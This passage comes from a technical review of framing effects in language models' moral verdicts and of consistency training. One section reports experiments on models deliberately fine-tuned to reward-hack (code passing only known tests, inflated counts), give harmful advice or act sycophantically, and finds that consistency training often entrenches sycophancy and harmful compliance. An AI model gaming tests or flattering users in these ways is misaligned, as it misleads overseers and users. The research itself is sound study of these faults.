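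Some of the value framings may also change the facts. In one of the paper's examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". The second description leaves out that anybody considers the post harmful. An automatic check gave the rewritten texts high scores for keeping the facts, and its ratings agreed fairly well with people's, but the average score can be high even if some pairs differ in this way.

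### Agreeing and disagreeing with the same proposal

A model may also have a yes-no bias, a tendency to answer "yes" or to answer "no" regardless of what that answer commits it to. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested this with 16 models and 14 dilemmas, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. They asked each model whether it agreed that the people involved "should" do something, and separately whether they "should not". Each model answered each version 30 times.

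To put the answers on one scale, Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for the act. Four small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, supported the act 24% of the time when the wording was "should" and 77% of the time when it was "should not". On average, the models gave nearly the same answers to opposite proposals, disagreeing with "should" 76% of the time and with "should not" 77% of the time. The change in support therefore doesn't show that their moral views reversed, since a model that disagreed with everything would go from 0% support to 100% without having any view about the act.

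Disagreeing with both versions can be coherent, since an act may be permissible without being required. Elkins and Chun found one such judgment among 198 answers that people had classified by hand. The hand classification also showed that the two-way measure overstated approval by 38%, because rejecting a prohibition isn't the same as endorsing the act. In 13% of the answers, the reasoning contradicted the stated decision. Another language model could not replace the human coders because it turned abstentions into verdicts.

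The commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were mostly more stable, though framing still shifted several models' verdicts substantially. Agreement between models fell from 73% on the "should" version to 59% on the "should not" version. Removing the randomness from the models' answers did not reduce the effect, so sampling noise did not cause it. Reasoning made at least one model, Grok 4.1, 57% less sensitive to framing.

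To be consistent, a model that agrees that someone "should" do something has to disagree that they "should not", so an invariance objective that rewards identical answers could strengthen the bias it is meant to remove. Before comparing the answers, the developer has to translate each one into a verdict on the act, allowing for acts that are permissible but not required and for answers that express no verdict.

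### Separating noise from framing

A simple calculation shows how noise and framing combine in a flip rate. Suppose a model calls an act permissible with probability p₁ under one framing and p₂ under another, and draws each answer independently. The chance that its verdicts differ is

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Two readings of the first text differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two readings of the second with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). If the noise floor is the average of these, subtracting it from the flip rate leaves

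flip rate − noise floor = (p₁ − p₂)²

With the 80% and 40% from the trolley example, the flip rate is 56% and the noise floor is 40%. The remaining 16 points are the square of the 40-point shift (0.4² = 0.16), so most of the flips are noise even though the framing has a large effect. If the model always gave its more probable verdict, it would flip every time and have no noise. Flip rates therefore can't be compared directly between studies that sample answers differently.

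The same equation shows why an experiment on people needs a repeat of each text as well as both framings. With a 22-point gap between groups and a noise floor of 14%, the expected flip rate is about 19% (0.14 + 0.22²) if the framing shifts everyone's probability by 22 points. It is 36% if the framing completely determines the verdicts of 22% of people and leaves the rest unaffected. A comparison of separate groups finds the same gap in both cases. Testing each person under both framings can distinguish the two cases, but only if the researcher also knows how often people change their verdict on an unchanged text, and if participants don't just repeat the verdict they remember.

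For models, we can only estimate how much of the variation is noise. In the Reddit study, random variation between readings of the same post would account for roughly 40–70% of the flips under surface edits, but only about 10–25% of those under viewpoint changes. For moral dilemmas in FRAGILE, plain paraphrase produced about a third as many flips as value framing, and nearly as many as the other two framings. The paraphrase flips reflect sensitivity to wording as well as random variation, so they are not all noise. These shares depend on which rewordings the researchers chose, and don't show how often the verdicts ordinary users receive would change.

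The systematic part also combines several effects. Retelling a quarrel in the third person can change the style, the closing question and the reader's impression of the narrator at once. Changing one feature at a time and rerunning every version would show which features matter, but not whether the model inferred different facts from the new wording or weighed the same facts differently.

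## What consistency training changes besides framing effects

Training a model to give more consistent verdicts doesn't necessarily improve them, and it can change behaviour unrelated to framing. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train models to give the same output when a request changes but its meaning doesn't, and applies the same idea to bias between groups of users. In experiments, however, consistency training has suppressed some kinds of misbehaviour and strengthened others.

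### Models trained to misbehave

Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave. This gave them 108 models, each with one of four faults:

- reward hacking, or cheating on how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests
- emergent misalignment, or broadly harmful answers that appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case risky financial advice
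- a spurious correlation, in which the model rates restaurant reviews as positive because they mention the ambiance
- sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then gave the models consistency training and measured the faults again. Two of their seven methods were bias-augmented and activation consistency training (BCT and ACT), which train a model to treat a prompt with a biasing cue like the clean prompt. In the other five, the model wrote its own training replies:

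- Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three replies.
- Diverse decoding produces three replies by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
- Multi-view consistency keeps a reply only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format.
- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its reply and train on the reply with the score attached.

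As a control, some models were trained on a single reply to each prompt, with no comparison or selection. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often each fault appeared.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
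| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Control | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking fell on average under all seven methods, and sycophancy rose under six. Because results varied widely between runs, Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs in which a fault became rarer. Across the seven methods, that share was 63% for reward hacking, 72% for emergent misalignment, 50% for the spurious correlation and 25% for sycophancy. They don't count a run with no change as a reduction, so sycophancy may not have risen in all of the other 75%.

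ACT and BCT may have reduced cheating so much partly because they damaged the models' general abilities. The models averaged 28% on MMLU after ACT and 26% after BCT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 52–53% after the other five methods.

Consistency training also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a test where higher scores mean more harmful help, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs.

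### Why agreement can entrench a habit

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens whatever behaviour is already stable and suppresses behaviour that changes from one reply to the next. Training on majority votes could have this effect. A habit that appears in 80% of a model's replies will appear in most of a set of five independent replies 94% of the time, while a habit that appears in 20% will do so only 6% of the time. Training on the majority behaviour would make the common habit more common and nearly eliminate the rare one.

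Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same rate, 76% and 78%, so how common a habit is can't be the whole explanation. Africa and Mani point instead to how much the replies resembled each other. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward-hacking replies varied, with some repeating a question to inflate a count and others guessing at test cases. When the researchers compared a small and a large Llama model's replies to the same prompts, the replies differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than measuring how much one model's behaviour changes with the prompt.

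In the largest models, which have 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose by 23 points on average and didn't fall in any of ten runs. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the behavior stable. That explanation would fit their account, but they proposed it after seeing the result and didn't measure coherence separately.

They also derived a condition for methods that select among replies. Let S be the score that the method uses to choose, and let M be 1 if a reply misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. The relevant quantity is

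η(s) = P(M = 1 | S = s)

or the chance that a reply with score s misbehaves. Suppose the method picks the highest-scoring of k independent replies. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen reply misbehaves at least as often as a single random reply would, and a larger k can only maintain or increase the rate. If η never rises, the opposite holds.

For example, suppose 60% of replies in the top half by score misbehave, as do 40% of those in the bottom half. A random reply then misbehaves 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random replies comes from the top half with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, so it misbehaves 57.5% of the time. A developer who selects moral verdicts by the model's confidence would therefore need to know whether the model's confident replies are also the biased ones.

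In the experiments, the score was usually a weak predictor of misbehaviour, with rates typically differing by less than ten points between low-scoring and high-scoring replies. Choosing among more candidates didn't steadily strengthen the effect on reward hacking, and training on one unselected reply worked about as well as anything else. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the change comes from a shift in distribution, meaning that the training replies as a group differ from the model's usual output. The control supports this for reward hacking, which fell by seven points without any selection.

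Sycophancy barely changed in the control, so they conclude that selection and refinement help to amplify it. But the score also predicted sycophancy poorly, and their own proposition implies that selection should then have little effect. The proposition also assumes that replies are independent and ranked by a score, which is true of only one of the seven methods, self-confidence. That method samples its replies at random, while the control always took the model's most probable next word, so the two differ in sampling as well as selection.

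### Opposite results on sycophancy

In the experiments by Irpan and colleagues, ACT and BCT made Gemma models roughly 10 to 15 points better at resisting a user's wrong suggestion. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the same two methods raised sycophancy by 19 and 10 points.

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to the models' starting points. Both methods take their target from the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary chat models, whose replies to clean prompts were usually free of sycophancy, so training spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani started with models they had already made sycophantic. They say that these models' replies to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, and that training reinforced the sycophancy.

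The effects of the five methods that train on the model's own replies also depended on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but didn't change noticeably in the version its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

The explanation is incomplete, though. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no user answer for the model to agree with. The prompt with the cue is worded differently throughout, whereas Irpan and colleagues matched activations only over text that both prompts shared. This difference, or the damage to the models' general ability, might also have contributed to the rise.

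The choice of target would matter in a moral quarrel too. Suppose a woman describes a dispute with her sister and ends with "I think I was right." A developer could delete that sentence to get a clean prompt, but the prompt would still give only her side of the story. If the model sides with her on the clean prompt, BCT would train it to side with her whether or not she states her opinion. The two replies would then match, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

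### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

A Google DeepMind team found a similar gap between consistency and good judgment in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They rewarded a Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters for arguing well about moral dilemmas, hoping it would also judge better. The dilemmas came from four classic novels. For each of the 156 they kept, a logic program confirmed that the character could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

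The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the winning arguments. If the preferred argument changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. The training had no loss that compared verdicts across framings, so any gain in consistency was a side effect.

The table shows results on dilemmas, advice posts and fables not used in training. The last column gives results for the original model when its prompt included four worked examples chosen to encourage the desired behaviour.

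| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the framing of the user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Answers indirectly | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

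Besides depending less on the order of the options, the trained model answered more directly. But it accepted the user's framing slightly more often and did slightly worse on the fables. When a larger Gemma model rescored the advice, acceptance of the user's framing also rose, by 4.3 points. The two judges often scored individual replies differently, so the direction of this change is more certain than its size.

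The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict accepts the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. With four examples, the model became very direct and consistent and accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts, which fits this idea. But the same examples made it side with both narrators much less often, so directness doesn't make a model worse on every measure.

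Two variants of the training, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning, produced the same broad pattern, but the researchers trained only one size of model and ran each version once. The experiment is good evidence that a consistency score can improve without judgment improving. It doesn't show what an explicit penalty for framing effects would do.

A developer could also seek consistency by making a model reason from one ethical theory. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried this in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* by prompting six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on 100 scenarios with labelled answers. Some prompts left the choice of theory open, and others prescribed one of five, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. Prescribing a theory cut accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4% when the models reasoned in set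 steps, but made almost no difference when they answered freely (53.8% and 54.0%).

The figures for prescribed theories are averages across all five, including any that suit a scenario badly, so a developer who chose the best theory for the task might lose less. Training on one theory might also have a different effect from prompting with it.

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues found that consistent reasoning may make a model's judgments harder to change. They challenged 40 chains of reasoning from a Llama and a Qwen model with persuasive arguments. When a single theory had dominated every step, the model changed its judgment in 68.3% of attempts, compared with 88.3% when the dominant theory had shifted. The researchers didn't control which cases produced consistent reasoning, so these cases may have been easier. They also challenged each chain three times, so the 120 attempts are not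 independent.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Consistency training can also cause over-invariance, where a model fails to change its verdict when a morally relevant feature of the case has changed. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model trained only to give the same answer to paraphrases of a question about a medical image ended up giving the same answer to every question. Adding a loss for wrong answers prevented this, but a model trained with such a loss may still ignore relevant changes that are rare in the training data.

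Researchers first studied the problem in image recognition. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that they could replace the visible content of almost any image without changing a network's output. They attributed this partly to the standard training loss, which doesn't reward a network for using the other relevant features once a few predict the label.

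Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that training for robustness can make a model more likely to miss changes that alter the right answer. One network for recognising handwritten digits was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change to the pixels within a set limit. The researchers altered images within that limit to try to turn one digit into another, then asked people to label the results. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and on 12% of those altered by hand, the latter being about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The guarantee held, but the limit allowed changes that altered the right answer.

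Tramèr and colleagues also proved that no easily built measure of similarity can avoid this. If a measure always placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, anyone could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one, so building the measure is as hard as recognising the digits. Likewise, a program that could always tell whether two texts call for the same moral verdict could judge new texts, given enough labelled cases. Developers therefore can't use automatic paraphrase checks to avoid the work of moral judgment.

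Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, tested directly whether invariance training causes over-invariance. Their networks had to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects all its points. The advantage of this task is that mathematics settles whether an edit changes the right answer. They used three edits:

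- attaching a new graph by one link, which can never change which of the original links belong in the tree
- attaching a new graph by two links, chosen so that one original link drops out of the tree
- lowering the cost of an original link so that it enters the tree and another drops out, without attaching anything.

They trained a network to ignore one-link attachments, using three versions of an invariance objective, and then tested it on all three edits.

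| Result on small graphs | Ordinary training | Invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly changes its answer after a one-link attachment | 2.9% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Responds to a two-link attachment | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Responds to a changed cost | about 99.5% | about 99.5% |

The network had partly learned to ignore attachments in general. Its accuracy on unedited graphs of this size hardly changed, and it still responded to changed costs, so neither test would have revealed the loss. This trade-off was avoidable. When Dong and Qin ran the ordinarily trained network on separate blocks of each graph, it made no wrong changes and responded to both relevant edits as well as before.

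A moral test could miss over-invariance in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a model to ignore added sentences about how upset the narrator was. Changing the number of people on a trolley track would be a poor test of whether the model still notices relevant facts. A better test would add a morally relevant sentence of similar length and tone, such as "She had told me I could take the money."

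Language models also overlook relevant edits without special consistency training. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models 50 programming problems and swapped key words, such as "maximum" for "minimum", in up to ten successive edits. They then ran the resulting code on the original problem's tests, where a pass meant the model had missed the change. Only 54% of the answers failed, and models marketed for their reasoning ability were no more sensitive to the edits than the others. When the researchers instead deleted most of a problem's description, the models still solved the original problem about 85% of the time.

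The 54% includes some programs that would have failed anyway, since the models couldn't solve 8–15% of the unedited problems. But the prompt kept the original function name, which often hinted at the old task. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with a neutral name, about 66% of the answers failed the original tests. The models had probably also seen many of these well-known problems in training, which would make it easier to repeat an old solution than a verdict on an unfamiliar quarrel.

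### Testing over-invariance on moral cases

No published study appears to test whether consistency training makes a model ignore morally relevant changes to a case as well as irrelevant ones. The closest work evaluates models without training them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gave eight models 1,000 moral cases with irrelevant changes and found that the moral features the models identified stayed largely the same in content. The paper notes that such tests are better at detecting failures than at certifying success. A model that also ignored relevant changes could pass.

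*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) includes two relevant tests. A model's verdict should stay the same when only punctuation or wording changes, and it should switch at most once as the harm in a case grows step by step. These tests identify erratic models, but a model that gives the same verdict at every level of harm passes both.

An experiment on the effect of training could combine these ideas with Dong and Qin's matched edits:

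1. Write each moral case in several framings with the same facts. For each framing, write a matched edit of similar length and position that changes one relevant fact. If the framings reword the sentence about a patient's consent, the matched edit could change "agreed to the operation" to "refused the operation". Add a relevant edit of a different kind elsewhere in the text.
2. Show each version to a separate group of people to learn how much each change moves human verdicts.
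3. Train copies of one model with ordinary labels, paraphrase augmentation, a consistency penalty at several strengths, and a separate soft label for each framing. Train another copy on its own unselected replies, so that the effect of agreement can be separated from that of self-training.
4. Test all the copies on new cases. Compare how far each change moves the model's probabilities with how far it moves people's verdicts, and repeat identical texts to measure noise.

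A penalty that works as intended shrinks the model's response to framing and leaves its response to both kinds of relevant edit unchanged. A model that has become over-invariant may respond less to the matched edits but still respond to the other relevant edits. In an extreme case, the model would represent a reframing and a matched edit by the same internal feature, so the squared penalty that reduces a 40-point framing gap to about 2 points would also reduce a justified 50-point change of verdict to about 2.4 points.

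If a model responded to 90% of relevant edits before training and 80% afterwards, a test with about 200 edited cases would usually be enough to detect the drop. Choosing the edits is harder, because it can't be proved mathematically that a fact is morally relevant. The researchers could start with changes that nearly everyone accepts as decisive, such as whether a patient consented, and leave contested ones for later.

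## Deciding which framing effects to remove and training accordingly

A model that ignores every change of framing may also ignore facts, and one that reproduces every framing effect copies people's mistakes along with their good reasons. A developer can try to avoid both problems by deciding before training which framings should affect the model's judgments.

### Five tests

A developer could draw five tests from the arguments for and against invariance and apply them to a pair of descriptions. Each test has a weakness, so none is safe to use alone.

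The implication test checks whether two descriptions imply each other. If they do, the invariance principle requires the same verdict for both. The test ignores what a speaker's choice of words can reveal, as when "15% of patients don't survive" suggests a riskier operation than "85% survive". It also treats descriptions as different when they differ only in trivial facts. Two accounts of a quarrel don't imply each other if only one mentions the rain, but the rain rarely affects who was wrong.

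The inference test is whether a reasonable reader would infer different facts from the two descriptions. If so, a change of verdict may be justified. A developer can find out what readers infer by asking them, but has to decide which inferences are reasonable. Readers might expect a man to be more violent when a text calls him "an immigrant" than when it calls him "a newcomer", and a model shouldn't copy that inference. The inferred fact also has to matter morally, which the developer must judge separately.

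The reason test is whether the framing points to a reason that somebody would cite to defend the verdict. It resembles the condition set by Stenseke and colleagues, who allow a model to be inconsistent if it can give a recognisable moral or contextual reason. But people and models can often find a reason after reaching a verdict, and a reason that stands out in one text may apply equally to the other.

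Judgments about reasons may still be steadier than verdicts. *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (Andow, 2018) reports a series of experiments on whether framing changes people's views about which features of a case matter morally. Andow doesn't think the results vindicate these intuitions, but argues that critics now have to show that framing distorts them too much.

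Models show a hint of the same pattern. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), unrelated unpleasant text made models less likely to choose the helpful act in a dilemma, and unrelated pleasant text made them more likely to. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, similar stories hardly affected the content of the moral features that models listed. The comparison is only suggestive, because one experiment measured choices and the other measured how similar two lists were.

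The second-look test is whether people keep both verdicts after seeing both framings. If they drop one, they presumably regard the difference as a mistake. However, people may keep conflicting verdicts because they don't notice the conflict, or drop one only to look consistent. Seeing the two texts together can also change how people read each one.

The steering test is whether an interested party could choose the framing to get the answer it wants. If so, developers have a reason to remove the framing's effect, even if the wording is sometimes informative. But an interested party can steer a model with nearly anything in a prompt, including the choice of which true facts to mention, so a developer who relied on this test alone would have to train the model to ignore nearly everything the user writes.

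### Eight kinds of framing

The table applies the tests to eight common differences between texts. "Remove" means the test supports giving the same verdict under both framings, and "keep" means it supports letting the verdict vary. The entries are judgments, and every entry for the second look is "unclear" for lack of evidence. A row has a conflict if it contains both "remove" and "keep".

| Framing | Implication | Inference | Reason | Second look | Steering | Conflict |
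|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answer options | remove | remove | remove | unclear | remove | no |
| "Should" or "should not" | remove | remove | remove | unclear | remove | no |
| "Saved" or "die" | remove | unclear | remove | unclear | remove | no |
| "Saving" or "killing" | remove | remove | keep | unclear | remove | yes |
| First or third person | remove | keep | remove | unclear | remove | yes |
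| Vivid detail | keep | keep | keep | unclear | remove | yes |
| Order of the cases | remove | remove | unclear | unclear | remove | no |
| Value-laden description | keep | keep | keep | unclear | remove | yes |

The "remove" entries for implication depend on careful preparation, such as writing "exactly 200" in the disease problem and converting each answer about "should" or "should not" into a verdict on the act.

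The conflict over "saving" and "killing" is fairly easy to settle. Someone who condemns turning the trolley might well say "it kills a man", which is a moral reason, but the man dies in both versions. So the reason test should favour keeping an effect only when the reason applies to one version and not the other.

A reader of a first-person account knows that one of the parties wrote it, which is some reason to suspect that it is one-sided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models use the viewpoint as a cue to the social situation. In their data, 37.9% of dilemmas kept their verdicts under surface edits but not when retold in the first or third person. If a developer stated in both versions who wrote the account, the first-person version would no longer give extra information, and the developer could then require the same verdict for both.

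Researchers disagree about whether vivid detail should affect moral decisions. Hwang and colleagues treat it as a change of presentation that should not affect them, while Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, treat it as morally relevant context. Sauter and Schirmer took dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would relieve suffering and added descriptions of that suffering, such as "terrified screams". In a survey of 132 people, the descriptions raised the preference for breaking the rule by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Most of the 22 models they tested also moved toward breaking it.

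The two studies use different kinds of detail. Screams are evidence of how badly somebody is suffering, so they change the case. Hwang and colleagues turn "censor the post" into "hit censor, stopping it from spreading", which adds little beyond the claim that censoring works. A developer would therefore have to decide pair by pair whether to remove the effect of vivid detail.

### An unsafe post or an open debate

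The effects of value-laden descriptions are the hardest to sort into those to remove and those to keep. The FRAGILE benchmark rewords "a post with harmful ideology" as "a post unsafe for people" in one version and "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another. The first wording appeals to care for others and the second to freedom of expression, but Hwang and colleagues describe the underlying facts as the same.

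There are good reasons to treat the two versions as the same case. Both describe the same post, and both could be accurate, since an ideology can endanger people and also be a subject of public debate. Neither version adds an event or changes what the post says. They differ in which value they bring to mind, and a competent moderator should consider both safety and free expression whichever word appears in the report. If the verdict depended on the word, anyone could get a post removed by calling it "unsafe".

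One argument against is that neither description implies the other. Instructions for making a poison are unsafe but not contested, while a proposal to raise taxes is contested but not unsafe. A moderator would also cite the danger to justify removing the post. A reader of the second version has no evidence of danger and some evidence that people are arguing in good faith.

As an invented example, suppose a moderator should remove a dangerous post with probability 0.9 and a harmless one with probability 0.1. If readers who see a post called "unsafe" reasonably think it is dangerous with probability 0.9, the moderator should remove it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If readers who see a post called a "contested idea" think it is dangerous with probability 0.3, the removal probability should be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.34. A consistency penalty that moved both probabilities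 to their average, 0.58, would make the model too lenient toward the first post and too harsh toward the second.

A model should give the word "unsafe" some weight, because people call dangerous posts unsafe more often than harmless ones. A defender of the benchmark could reply that the word is only somebody's opinion, but that is a reason to give it less weight, not to ignore it. The "open debate" version also drops the original text's description of the ideology as harmful. Without further context, the two short descriptions present different cases, so a developer should keep them out of the consistency penalty.

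A developer can repair the pair by putting the missing facts in both texts. Each could quote the post and add that some readers consider it unsafe while others see it as part of an open debate. One text could open with the first view and the other with the second. Any difference in the verdict would then come from emphasis, and the developer could reasonably try to remove that difference.

FRAGILE's quality control doesn't settle such disputes. Hwang and colleagues had a language model score each rewrite from 1 to 5 for how well it kept the facts. Rewrites needed at least a 3 to pass, which allows one or two peripheral details to change. For value-laden rewrites, they told the model to accept value-laden words and penalise only new factual claims or missing core facts. The model therefore had to classify "unsafe" as either a factual claim or a value-laden word, which is the point in dispute.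 Value-laden rewrites averaged 4.44, compared with 4.95 for rewrites that changed the time horizon.

Two rewrites changed the facts of their scenarios even though both received the maximum score of 20 across the four criteria. In one base scenario, sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster that might end civilisation. In the rewrite, the sacrifice is "the one action that will prevent it", which rules out any other way to stop the disaster. Many people would consider that decisive. In the other, funding for a community's "immediate needs" becomes funding for its "enduring needs", so the money goes to a different purpose.

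### Training on the sorted framings

After sorting, the developer has groups of framings for each case. Framings belong in the same group if they should receive the same verdict, and in different groups if the wording carries relevant information. The developer also writes contrast pairs, in which a small edit changes a relevant fact and the verdict must change. One loss can use all of this:

L = Σ H(t(· | x, g), q(· | x, f)) + λ Σ JSD(q(· | x, f), q(· | x, f′)) + μ Σ max(0, m − [q(wrong | x₂) − q(wrong | x₁)])

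- The first sum covers every text. H is the cross-entropy and t is the target for group g, to which framing f belongs. Separate targets for separate groups make this a frame-conditional target.
- The second sum is the consistency penalty. It covers only pairs of framings f and f′ from the same group.
- The third sum covers the contrast pairs, where x₂ is the version in which the act is worse. The margin m is the smallest increase in the probability of "wrong" that the developer will accept. The model pays nothing once the increase reaches m.

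The weights λ and μ set how much the penalty and the contrast pairs count.

In the example of the surgeon who presses a reluctant patient to have an operation, the developer writes one group of two texts with "15% of patients don't survive" and another with "85% survive", varying only the sentence structure within each group. If the targets for "wrong" are 0.65 and 0.40, as in the earlier calculation, the penalty makes the model's answers more similar within each group but not between the groups. If all four texts also gave the usual death rate for such operations, they would form a single group with one target.

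In a contrast pair, the surgeon operates in both texts, but the patient finally agrees in one and refuses in the other. Suppose the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5 when the patient agrees and 0.7 when the patient refuses. With a margin of 0.4, the pair adds 0.2 to the third sum. The developer needs to know only which act is worse and roughly by how much, not the right probability for either text.

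The choice of t matters most where the wording is informative. People's raw verdicts include any part of the framing effect that no inference justifies, so the developer could instead ask readers what they infer about the operation and calculate the target from their answers. The calculation also requires a verdict for each possible fact.

### Which parts researchers have tested

No published study appears to train a model on moral verdicts with all three parts of this loss. Soft labels and consistency penalties have each worked on other tasks. Kolluri and colleagues ran the closest test of separate targets, on social science experiments.

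Two studies combined a pull toward agreement with contrast pairs. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They made harmless edits by swapping words for synonyms and meaningful edits by swapping a word for its antonym. One version of their loss adds

α d(x, x_syn) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_ant))

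to the usual loss for wrong answers, where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. It pulls the synonym version toward the original and pushes the antonym version at least m away. The table shows how often an attacker who searched for suitable words could make BERT fail.

| Training | Wrongly changes its answer after synonym swaps | Wrongly keeps its answer after an antonym swap |
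|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Synonyms only | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 26.7% | 35.5% |

Training on synonyms alone made the model miss more changes of meaning. Trained on both kinds of edit, it did better than the ordinary model on both measures at the same accuracy, about 84%. But it lost more than half of the protection against synonym swaps that training on synonyms alone had given, so a developer who adds contrast pairs may have to accept some remaining sensitivity to wording. The edits were also imperfect, and Chen and colleagues note that replacing "race" with its synonym "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning.

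Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used a similar combination on reward models. A language model listed the qualities that make a chatbot's answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrote answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model had to rank the better version higher. On other pairs, it had to give both answers the same score. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ the logistic function, the loss for a pair with a clear winner is −log σ(Δ), and the loss for a tie is

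−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is lowest when Δ is zero.

With Gemma 2 9B, the combined method ranked answers correctly 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for standard training. Every version that included ties did better than training on contrast pairs alone. But on difficult chat questions, a Qwen model trained with the combined method was three points less accurate than one trained with an earlier method for making reward models robust.

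Srivastava and colleagues created most of their ties by pairing two different answers with an unrelated question, so that neither was useful. They therefore didn't have to judge whether two texts were equivalent. They also tried paraphrases, but warn that rewriting an answer can accidentally change its relevant content.

A developer could adapt this method to moral verdicts by putting each of two descriptions of the surgeon before an unrelated case about a broken promise. The verdict on the promise should be the same both times, whatever the descriptions reveal about the surgeon. This would train a model to ignore emotional text about something else, like the distractors described above, and nobody would have to decide whether "unsafe" and "contested" mean the same thing. It might not help when the loaded words describe the case itself.

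### Testing both kinds of error

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea of testing harmless and meaningful edits side by side from software testing to language processing, with a method called CheckList. In an invariance test, the tester makes an edit that shouldn't affect the answer, such as changing the place name in a tweet about an airline, and expects the model to rate the tweet's mood the same as before. In a directional expectation test, the edit should move the answer a particular way, or at least not the opposite way. For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet shouldn't make the rating more positive.

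One commercial system failed 20.8% of the tests that changed a place name and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase. In both kinds of test, the tester checks only how two ratings relate, so no tweet needs a known correct rating. Such tests are useful for moral cases, where people may disagree about the verdict but agree that operating without consent makes a surgeon's conduct worse.

Once the framings are sorted, the developer can run invariance tests within each group and directional tests on the contrast pairs, using cases that the model hasn't trained on. Informative framings need their own directional test. The model should give "wrong" a higher probability when the text says "15% don't survive" than when it says "85% survive", and the gap should shrink when both texts include the usual death rate. The developer should report the failure rate for each type of test separately, because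 a model that always gives the same verdict never fails an invariance test.

Agreement with people on the original cases can't replace these tests. Sauter and Schirmer found that models whose verdicts matched people's on the base dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to changes of context as people did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the base dilemmas and OpenHermes on only 35%, but OpenHermes's verdicts shifted more like people's in response to emotional descriptions.

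### Alternatives to sorting

Sorting thousands of pairs is slow, so a developer may prefer a procedure that the model follows with every case.

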